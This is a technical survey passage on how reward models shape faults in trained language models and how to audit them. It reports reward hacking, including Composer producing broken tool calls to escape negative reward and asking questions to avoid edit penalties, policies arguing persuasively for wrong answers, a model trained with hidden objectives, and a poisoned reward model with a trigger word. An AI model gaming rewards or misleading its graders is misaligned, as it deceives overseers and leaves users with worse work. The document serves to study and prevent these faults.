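The researchers' other approach was to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response had none of the listed habits and the rejected response had at least one. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. A policy trained against it also improved and then declined. The researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found mostly different flaws. One was nearly the opposite of the earlier long-windedness, with replies as curt as "Night."

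The policy's habits changed when the reward model changed. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the reward model shapes those habits, but it isn't conclusive because two runs can also differ by chance. The change also suggests that a list of known faults poorly predicts what a policy will do after its reward model is repaired.

### The right answer in another task's format

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, found a fault that a program could count exactly. They trained policies on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The instructions required different answer formats for two of the datasets: four hash signs before the final answer for GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and a LaTeX box around it for the harder MATH problems.

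The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B before training and after training with each of five rewards. The first three are scalar reward models, including the Skywork model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces.

| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99% | 19.80% |
| Skywork V2, Llama version | 0.00% | 35.80% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen version | 0.00% | 67.00% |
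| Seed-X | 0.00% | 72.60% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 91.96% | 56.20% |
| Correctness checks for mathematics | 95.30% | 53.80% |

The three policies that scored zero could still do arithmetic, since they improved on the harder problems. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies now used the MATH format for both datasets. A boxed answer is well formed, so this is a failure to follow instructions rather than a formatting error. However, a program that looks for the hash signs will not find the answer.

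The starting policy and the training data were the same in every row, so the choice of reward mattered. Nobody tested whether the scalar models preferred the box or ignored the instruction. A preference is plausible, because Wu and colleagues had found that several earlier reward models gave an answer a higher score when it was boxed. Answers in the required format weren't too rare to reinforce, since the policy answered about a third of the GSM8K problems correctly before training and so was already writing many of them.

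The same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.5% to between 1.2% and 16.2% with the scalar models, but it also fell to 42.4% with the correctness checks, so the scalar models probably don't account for the whole drop. Feng and colleagues describe the format switch only for Qwen3-8B.

### Reasoning outside the tags

Policies can also learn to put text in the wrong place when no learned reward model is involved. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions. They prompted it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A short program gave a reward of −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one.

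The researchers describe six stages of training. The policy first ignored the format, then followed it at great length, and then more concisely. Next it announced the answer at the start of its reasoning. After that it wrote the reasoning before the opening tag and left little more than the answer inside. Responses with an invalid format lost a point, so the program's check evidently allowed text before the tag. In the last stage, the policy mostly moved the reasoning back inside. When the researchers penalised early answers, the policy found other ways to reveal the answer. The researchers illustrate the stages with examples but don't report how often each fault occurred.

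Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, call reasoning outside the tags "structural non-compliance". They subtracted a penalty when the text before the opening tag exceeded a word limit, and another when the reasoning resembled a bare statement of the answer. In one comparison, 13% of responses were structurally non-compliant without the penalties and 2% with them.

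The results don't show that training causes the fault. The table gives the combined rate of both faults on 200 questions from the dataset used in training.

| Model | Before training | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3% | 11% | 6% |

Qwen2.5-3B broke the rules most often before training, and even training without the penalties made it more compliant. The same training made Llama 3.2-3B worse, but only by a few percentage points. On health questions from another benchmark, Llama broke the rules slightly more often with the penalties (36%) than without them (32%). Tarek and Beheshti counted faults with the same rules that triggered the penalties, so they would not detect a policy that had learned to evade those rules.

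### How much of a preference gets through

None of these experiments compares the size of a reward model's preference with the size of the change in the policy. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) could make that comparison in *Behavioral Canaries* because they planted the preference themselves. They wanted a way to detect whether a company trains its models on customers' private documents.

In 1% of the training examples, they put a marker in the document and added an instruction to the question. The instruction was to insert an odd sequence, such as eleven random capital letters, if the document contained the marker. They then tilted the simulated feedback slightly toward responses that did so. A reward model trained on this feedback should score the sequence higher when the marker is present, and a policy trained against it should become more likely to write the sequence. The researchers measured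 both effects on documents they had kept out of training:

reward model's preference = average of r(response with the sequence | marker) − r(the same response | no marker)

policy's preference = average of log π(sequence | marker) − log π(sequence | no marker)

| Task | Reward model's preference | Policy's preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Meeting summaries | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

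A policy preference of 0.08 means the marker made the sequence about 8% more likely, and 0.12 means about 13%. Chen and colleagues describe training as a lossy channel that passes on roughly a fifth of the reward model's preference. Applying that fraction to other preferences would be a mistake.

The reward model's preference is a difference in scores, whose scale is arbitrary, while the policy's is a difference in log probabilities. In the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every score by 10 would leave the updates and the resulting policy unchanged, but the ratio would fall from 17% to 1.7%.

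The ratio also depends on how far training goes. Under the exponential formula for the optimal policy, a score gap of 0.48 shifts the log odds by 0.48 / β. That is 12 at the β of 0.04 that Chen and colleagues used with GRPO, and 48 at the 0.01 they used with PPO. The observed shift was 0.08. They trained for only one pass over the data, and only 1% of the examples carried the marker. This probably explains more of the weak effect than the KL penalty, which they suggest as the cause, because a penalty this small would allow a shift more than 100 times larger.

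The effect was strongest for random capital letters, weaker for emojis and weakest for runs of punctuation such as "!?!?". The policy would almost never produce the sequence of random capitals by itself, so it needed the instruction in the question. An accidental preference for a formatting error comes with no such instruction. When the researchers reduced the share of altered examples to 0.1%, the effect nearly vanished. Switching between PPO and GRPO, or between two small base models, made no statistically significant difference.

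Even policies trained in the same way varied. For each task, Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with the marked documents and 50 without documents. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents correctly flagged 67% of those trained with them on the question task and 60% on the summary task. A single training run is therefore a weak test of whether a small preference passes to the policy.

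### Faults the policy has read about

A policy might also produce a fault because its training data describes the fault as something reward models score highly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model that does this. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, or Python code higher if its variable names break the language's usual style. They did not measure these errors in a real reward model.

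The researchers generated documents that presented the invented biases as research findings, including fake paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. They continued a Claude model's pretraining on these documents, but this alone hardly changed its behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on responses that exploited 47 of the biases and ran reinforcement learning with a simulated reward that favoured the same 47. They removed fine-tuning examples where any of the other five biases could have applied, and left those five out of the simulated reward.

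The model began exploiting the 47 biases much more often, as intended. It also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although it had only read about them and had never been rewarded for exploiting them. In a further test, the prompt included a news article about a newly discovered preference for code blocks. When asked about an unrelated article on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

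*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents, but used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. A language model counted how many of the described biases each response exploited, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the two lowest. Again, they used no real reward model. Llama exploited the held-out biases more often after DPO, which matches the original result.

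Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, by contrast, increased the trained biases but made the held-out ones rarer than they had been after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have appeared but did not, which would have taught the model to avoid it. The test with news articles also replicated poorly. Llama was only slightly more likely to adopt a preference when an article attributed it to reward models rather than to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For the Claude model, the corresponding difference had grown by 11 percentage points during training.

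Generalisation to untrained biases therefore depends on the model and the training method. These experiments show one way a model could learn a fault, but they are not evidence of what real reward models prefer. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their documents were unusually explicit about the biases. Real training data may include papers on reward-model biases, but neither group tested whether a model learns a fault from training on such ordinary papers.

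### Finding changes without a suspect

Counting a habit requires someone to suspect it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead compare the model before and after training on ordinary web text. At each position, both versions give every possible next token a logit, which is its score before conversion into a probability. The method takes the difference for each token v:

Δ(v) = logit of v after training − logit of v before training

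The method lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position and counts how often each one appears across the lists. On models that researchers had trained to have hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method requires the logits of both versions of the model, so a developer can use it more easily than an outsider. It might also detect a habit like triple spacing, because runs of spaces are tokens too. However, it can't identify which part of the reward produced a change.

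Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses instead. They train a reward model to compress each response into features relevant to preferences, then measure how far a new response's features lie from those of the starting policy's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking stood out as outliers, so the share of outliers can serve as a warning during training. The method may miss formatting errors, however, because the compression may discard spacing if it never mattered in the preference data.

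### Missing text that looks like reward hacking

A fault in the training software can also make reward rise while quality falls. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that standard RLHF made policies more convincing but not more correct. In one task, the policy receives a story and a question with two possible answers, then chooses one answer and argues for it. During training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

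Researchers who later reran the published code reproduced this result, but found that each trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut every story to 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the originals and judged that most no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. The policy therefore often lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not check its choice, but training could still reward arguments that sounded persuasive.

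The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that could read longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore made the policy much less accurate but doesn't fully explain the earlier decline. The older policy model or the lack of written reasoning probably contributed.

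They reran only one of the paper's settings, with a single reward model. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story to imitate human graders who have no time to read it. Both may be true, but the experiment then measures what happens when a grader lacks the evidence. We can infer little from it about whether the same reward model would favour a false argument if it were given the story.

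### Symptoms and causes

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. None of the studies reports how often a trained policy wrote triple spaces or left a code block open, so whether training makes those two faults more common remains untested.

| Symptom in the policy's output | Study | Was the reward model shown to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with "Okay"; stories that contain "galactic" | Baldo and colleagues | Partly. They spread when the reward model was the only reward, but there were no matched pairs. |
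| Reasoning that names the source of the prompts | Baldo and colleagues | Not directly. The reward model did not score the reasoning. |
| Garbled fragments and system logs in stories | Baldo and colleagues | No. They appeared in high-scoring stories, but nobody tested their effect on the score. |
| Arithmetic answers in another task's format | Feng and colleagues | Largely. Other rewards avoided the fault in the same policy, but nobody tested the preference itself. |
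| Reasoning before the opening tag | Zhang and colleagues (*Med-RLVR*); Tarek and Beheshti | No. The rewards were rules, and one untrained model already broke the format often. |
| A planted sequence of odd characters | Chen and colleagues | Yes, but the researchers created the preference. |
| Chocolate in recipes and other invented quirks | Marks and colleagues; Sheshadri and colleagues | No. The biases were fictional, and no real reward model took part. |
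| Persuasive arguments for wrong answers | *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | Doubtful. Both models lacked text they needed. |
| More bold text and lists | *From Lists to Emojis* | Partly. Some reward models preferred them, but both also increased with one trained on data that contained neither. |
| Bare openers such as "Thought Process:" | Zhao and colleagues | Yes. The LLM judge accepted about 90% of them as correct. |
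| A single bracket or long gibberish | Huang and colleagues | Yes. The verifier's reward rose as the policy adopted them, and it accepted similar answers in separate tests. |

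## Deployed assistants: tracing a strange output to its cause

Deployed assistants can produce strange text for reasons not in the table above, even if the reward model is sound. The cause may be the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before each conversation), the decoder that picks each token from the model's probabilities, or the servers that run the assistant. A few companies have published investigations that name a cause.

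### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces irrelevant content in a deployed assistant to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often users saw either word.

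The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

A prompt that asks for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins even if training didn't encourage it. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored responses with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but that percentage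 requires at least 21. If there were 21, and the reward was equally likely to favour either kind of response in each, it would favour the words in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time.

The compared responses were not matched pairs, so one with a goblin in it may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The comparison shows that responses with creature words tended to score higher, which is enough for training to make those words more common, but it doesn't show how much the words themselves added to the score.

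OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. For instance, if they tripled from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Training would have this effect if it added the same amount to the logit of "goblin" whatever the prompt. Adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to any token's logit triples its odds. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this spread because it treats every prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change its responses to others.

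Later training probably reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reused its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A fault caused by a reward can therefore remain in the training data after developers remove the reward.

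OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The drop required no change to the model, because the personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice.

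The case concerns word choice in well-formed sentences. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, much like the "Okay" openings in Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs. The case is good evidence that a small preference in one reward can reach millions of ordinary conversations, but only indirect evidence about formatting errors such as broken tags or triple spaces.

The post also leaves out why the reward favoured creatures, how large the preference was, and whether the reward came from a scalar model or an LLM judge. It doesn't separate the reward's effect on GPT-5.5 from that of the fine-tuning data, and it has no figures for a model trained after both repairs, so nobody outside the company can tell which repair mattered more.

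### Broken tool calls in a coding assistant

A second case does involve broken format. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer with rewards based on how users react to its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that this process lets the company release a new version about every five hours. Composer often makes tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. If the structure is wrong, the call fails.

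When training its Composer model, Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

Nothing scored the broken calls, so no reward model rewarded them. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the update rule, but each failed attempt with a valid call probably made such attempts less likely on hard tasks. Some of the lost probability would then have gone to broken calls, which no update discouraged. They don't report how common the broken calls became or how much less common they were after the repair.

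The same reward also let Composer avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of making an edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Composer asked more questions and edited less until the team noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

### Similar symptoms from faulty servers

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received English answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, or code with syntax errors. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company misconfigured some of its servers on 25 August, and an error in a performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Readers of Baldo and colleagues' study might have suspected the reward instead, because stray Chinese characters also appeared in the stories that their policy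 wrote during reinforcement learning.

When and where the fault appeared supports this explanation. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The same models did not show it on other companies' cloud platforms. A habit stored in a model's weights would have appeared there too and would not have started in three models on the same day.

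Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The remaining bug was in the step that selects the most probable next tokens. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first, so the step sometimes dropped the most probable token. A faster, approximate method of finding the top tokens also returned completely wrong results when certain numbers of requests were processed together.

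This last bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the problem since December 2024 with a workaround for a related fault. It removed the workaround on 26 August because it believed it had fixed the cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

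The following month, OpenAI found a decoding fault in Codex that made some answers switch language mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces the switches to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required structure. The bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model continued from them. In the published example, an explanation of some English-language code ends with a fluent, relevant sentence in Korean, which shows that a decoding fault can produce coherent text.

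The Codex team reached this result by ruling out possible causes. They changed their feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it, and they tested different hardware, software versions and prompts. They also compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, which they concluded were harmless.

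System prompts can also cause problems. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant's code worse, even though the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

### Telling the causes apart

Anyone with access to the model and its training records can run tests based on these cases. The table shows what each cause would normally produce. "Template fault" here includes a bad system prompt.

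| Test | Reward | Fine-tuning data | Template | Decoding or servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the saved weights on separate, trusted software | Fault remains | Fault remains | Remains only with the faulty template | Fault disappears |
| Check the model before reinforcement learning | Fault absent or rarer | Fault already present | No link to training stage | No link to training stage |
| Count the fault at successive training steps | Usually grows | May grow, shrink or stay level | No steady trend | No steady trend |
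| Change servers and sampling settings | Usually remains | Usually remains | Remains if the template does | Changes or disappears |
| Score matched pairs | Version with the fault scores higher | No preference needed | No preference needed | No preference needed |

A habit's growth during reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward favoured it, because random rewards may also amplify habits. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that clipping, the limit on the size of each update, amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Others are that the model had already seen the test problems, or that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation*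 (2025) notes that further experiments found no consistent gain from random rewards, so the matter is unsettled.

In a control run, developers can shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the same set of scores but breaks their connection with the text. If the fault spreads just as quickly with shuffled scores, the reward model's preference isn't needed to explain it.

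Sampling settings also need care because they affect how often learned faults appear, too. The temperature T controls how strongly the decoder favours probable tokens. It replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose a fault depends on a single choice between two tokens and the wrong one has a probability of 1%. The fault appears in 1% of responses at a temperature of 1, but in only 0.01% at 0.5. The decoder is working correctly at both temperatures, so comparing two decoders at the same settings is more informative than changing the temperature.

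Matched pairs test the reward model most directly, but they can miss a reward that applies only under conditions the test doesn't cover. The goblin reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so testing the rewards for ordinary prompts might have shown no preference for goblins. In Composer's case, there was no score to compare. Developers therefore need to test every reward used in training under the conditions where it applied, and to check which responses the training software threw away.

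### An assistant that appends a script

Suppose an assistant answers a question about how long to boil an egg, then adds an unrequested Python script for a timer. Several users report similar answers to other everyday questions.

Checking the raw tokens is the easiest first step. A model normally writes a special marker at the end of its reply, and the software stops there. If the script comes after that marker, the software failed to stop and the model kept writing, which is a decoding or template fault. If the script comes before the marker, it is part of the reply, and engineers can check whether the system prompt mentions code or the software inserted examples from a programming product.

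The engineers then run the saved weights on trusted software with a plain template. They ask the final model and earlier saved versions the same 2,000 everyday questions. Suppose 10 answers contain an unrequested script before reinforcement learning, 30 halfway through and 120 at the end. Chance would move the first count by only about 3 in either direction, so it doesn't explain the increase. The model may have learned the habit from the fine-tuning data, since it was there at the start, but something in the later training made it twelve times as common.

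To find out whether the reward model caused this, the engineers take answers that contain a script and score each one three ways: as written, with the script deleted, and with the script replaced by irrelevant prose of the same length. If the script adds 0.8 points and the prose adds 0.7, the reward model is mostly rewarding length, and removing scripts from its training data would help little. If the prose adds nothing, the model is rewarding the code or something closely tied to it.

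The reward model may not favour scripts in everyday answers. The reward for programming tasks may rightly favour working code, and the habit may have spread from those tasks to everyday answers, as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. In that case, the policy might still write scripts even if the reward model penalised them on all everyday questions. The engineers could repeat part of the training without the programming tasks and see whether the scripts still spread. A run that changes only the suspected reward would provide stronger evidence than any comparison of existing responses, though it would cost more.

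### What outsiders can observe

A user can do only a few of these tests. Sending the same prompt to one model through several cloud platforms can expose a serving fault, as differences between platforms did for Claude, provided that the platforms use the same template and settings. This comparison can't show whether a reward or the fine-tuning data caused the output, since both change the same weights. Telling them apart requires the versions of the model saved during training and the rewards themselves, which laboratories rarely publish. Scoring the output with a public reward model is a poor substitute, because the assistant's developers may have used one that scores outputs differently.

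The timing of a fault is at most weak evidence of its cause. If the fault appears with a new model, the company may have changed the rewards, data, system prompt and serving software all at once. If it appears between releases, a change to the serving software or prompt is more likely, but the company may also have changed the weights, since some companies update their models often. Cursor can do so every five hours.

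Counts of visible faults can also mislead. OpenAI had instructed Codex not to mention creatures. The company had released that part of the software, so people could see it was suppressing a habit before it explained why. Anyone who counted goblins in Codex's answers with that instruction in place would have underestimated how strongly training had taught the model to mention them.

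## How to audit a reward model before training a policy

A reward-model audit looks for preferences in the reward model that could cause faults in the policy, before the policy learns them. Tracing a fault after release can require saved versions of the policy, the training records and a repeated training run. There is no agreed standard for these audits, but the available methods can be naturally ordered from quick tests of single faults to a short training run.

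### Score what training will score

The audit should start by sending test responses through the same software that training will use, with the same chat template and length limit. Otherwise, the scores may differ from those the policy would receive in training. Auditors can check that the setups match by saving the exact text that reaches the reward model, which also shows whether the software strips stray markers or cuts off the ends of long responses. They should place faults both early and late in the test responses and include some responses near the length limit.

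Auditors should test every reward used in the training run under the conditions where it applies, such as the personality prompt in OpenAI's goblin case. If training adds a length penalty or a format check to the reward model's score, they should also test the combined score, because the policy learns from it.

### Insert the faults with a program

A program can insert most formatting errors and some irrelevant content. It makes the same edit every time and changes nothing else in the response, whereas a language model asked to break a table may also reword the sentence next to it.

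| Fault | How to insert it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unclosed code fence | Delete the line that closes the last code block | The original wasn't already cut off by the length limit |
| Broken JSON | Delete the final bracket | A parser accepts the original and rejects the edited version |
| Broken HTML | Delete a closing tag | The tag is one that HTML requires, since some are optional |
| Broken LaTeX | Delete the symbol that ends a formula | The formula no longer displays |
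| Extra spacing | Put three spaces between words | Code blocks stay unchanged, since spaces can alter what code does |
| Repeated block | Paste a second copy of a paragraph below the first | The paragraph isn't a refrain or a quotation that should repeat |
| Leftover template token | Add the marker that opens the user's turn | The marker survives until scoring |
| Second dialogue turn | Append an invented user question and an answer to it | The result is similar with the template's markers and with plain labels |
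| Unrelated code | Append a short program for another task | The result is similar with several different programs |

A language model has to write other irrelevant content, such as a digression on a related topic. He et al. found that such edits are cleaner if a language model first checks that the feature is present and marks the passages to change. When the task was to remove a feature, a judge rated the edits 8.0 out of 10 with a plain instruction and 9.3 with these extra steps.

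### Matched pairs and controls

The auditors then take responses from the starting policy, since training will begin with similar text, and make a faulty copy of each. They should build and report the pairs separately for each topic, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, as they did for triple spaces. If the starting policy already makes a mistake, auditors can also correct it and check whether the score falls.

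Two controls help interpret the results. The first is to make a harmless edit, such as changing "for example" to "for instance", which shows how much scores move when nothing important has changed. If this edit shifts the average score by 0.3 points, a shift of 0.3 for a broken tag is no evidence that the model rewards broken tags. The second is to insert random words of the same length as the fault being tested, which shows how much of the fault's effect comes from length.

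Another useful test is to score random text as a complete response. The text should score far below real answers. If it doesn't, the software may not be passing the response to the reward model.

For each fault and topic, auditors should report both the bias strength and how often the faulty version wins, because one can indicate a bias toward the fault when the other does not. Suppose a fault adds 10 points to the scores of 5% of responses and subtracts 0.1 points from the rest. Its bias strength is about 0.4, although the faulty version wins only 5% of the time. If the score differences are instead normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the faulty version wins about 61% of the time. In the first case, auditors should check what the 5% have in common, since training could strongly reinforce the fault in those responses.

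### How many pairs to score

The number of pairs depends on the smallest preference worth finding. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a fault worth 0.4 points by about 55, enough to raise it from 0.1% of responses to 5%. Suppose that auditors want to detect a mean gap of this size, and that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5. The approximate number of pairs is:

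n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / d²

Here d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With s = 1.5 and d = 0.4, the result is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.4², or about 110 pairs.

For 50 faults, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.1%, which raises z₁ to 3.29. Each fault then needs about 240 pairs. Testing the 50 faults separately on 20 topics makes 1,000 tests, and each needs about 340 pairs.

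That comes to 6,800 original responses and 340,000 faulty copies to score, though there is no text to generate and no policy to train. Screening all the combinations with a few dozen pairs each, then retesting the suspicious ones on new prompts, takes less scoring but will miss more of the weaker preferences.

Each pair should come from a different prompt, because ten pairs from one prompt give less information than ten pairs from ten prompts. Halving the gap the test must detect quadruples the number of pairs needed. At 80% power, the test misses one in five real preferences of the chosen size, so a result that shows no preference should include a confidence interval for how large a preference the reward model could still have.

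### Read what the reward model selects

Inserting faults into responses tests whether the reward model would favour those faults if the policy produced them. To find faults the starting policy already produces, auditors can sample many responses from it and read the ones with the highest scores. If they sample 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, the top-scoring response to each prompt is also the one best-of-64 sampling would return.

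Auditors should compare the winners with randomly chosen responses, because a fault that is common among winners may be just as common everywhere. If 1% of all responses contain a fault and the fault doesn't affect the reward model's scores, about 1% of the winners will contain it too. If the fault always gave a response the top score, it would appear in 47% of the winners, because that is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 64 responses has it. For a fault in 0.1% of responses, that share is only 6%, so this comparison is weak at detecting rare faults.

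An automated search like Wang and colleagues' comes next, because it can find faults missing from both the list and the samples. The auditor can then add these faults to the list for the next audit.

### Finish with a pilot run

A short training run tests whether the policy picks up any of the preferences found so far. The run should use the real starting policy, reward and KL penalty, and auditors should save checkpoints. They can use a program to count the listed faults in fresh responses from each checkpoint. In 2,000 responses, a fault that occurs at a rate of 0.1% appears about twice. A rise to 1%, or about 20 responses, is easy to see, but a rise to 0.2% is not. Several runs give a more reliable answer than one.

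A pilot can also end too early. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to exploit the verifier only after about 450 updates, so a pilot of 100 updates would have missed this. Developers should therefore keep counting faults through the main run, when they can also add penalties for new habits, as Baldo and colleagues did.

### Looking inside the reward model

Matched pairs measure a preference without showing how the network represents it. One way to look inside is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses another model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry corresponds to one recognisable feature. With h as the internal numbers for a token, the list is:

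z = ReLU(W · h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b so that a second step can rebuild h from z. It also penalizes the size of z, which keeps most of z's entries at zero.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study edits that reverse a reward model's ranking without changing which response is better. The researchers started with pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly and made three kinds of edit. First, they had GPT-4o repeatedly reword the parts of both responses that most affected the score until the ranking flipped. Second, they appended a warning to the better response and a reassuring phrase to the worse one. Third, they put a trigger word in the prompt for a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned during training.

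The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from edited pairs whose ranking had flipped. For each pair, it received the difference between the two responses' features, averaged over all their tokens. On safety questions scored by the Skywork model that favours triple spaces, the classifier identified reworded pairs with 94.6% accuracy using the features and 50.9% using the raw internal numbers. For appended phrases, the figures were 93.9% and 68.9%. For the trigger word in the poisoned model, they were 92.7% and 54.3%. The features helped much less for appended phrases on factual questions, where the classifier already reached 98.1% accuracy with the raw numbers.

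These results show that the edits can be detected from the features, but not that the classifier detects unstable preferences in general. The comparison pairs were unedited, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize GPT-4o's wording. An auditor would also want to test it on rewordings that left the ranking unchanged.

The paper tests two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the features that the edits raised most. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the score. This adjustment is trained to restore the right order in edited pairs and to stay near zero on ordinary pairs. The table gives results on the safety questions. Before any repair, RewardBench 2 accuracy was 87.0% for the Skywork model and 41.8% for the poisoned model.

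| Edit and reward model | Repair | Flipped rankings restored | Correct rankings kept | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, Skywork | Steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Rewording, Skywork | Correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Appended phrases, Skywork | Steering | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Appended phrases, Skywork | Correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Trigger word, poisoned model | Steering | 95.1% | 95.6% | 41.3% |
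| Trigger word, poisoned model | Correction | 21.3% | 97.7% | 41.5% |

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common the problem is. Residual correction restored 20.5% of the rankings that rewording had flipped, but it reversed 6.2% of those that were right. It would improve overall accuracy only if such rewording affected more than about 23% of pairs. For appended phrases, the break-even point is about 5%.

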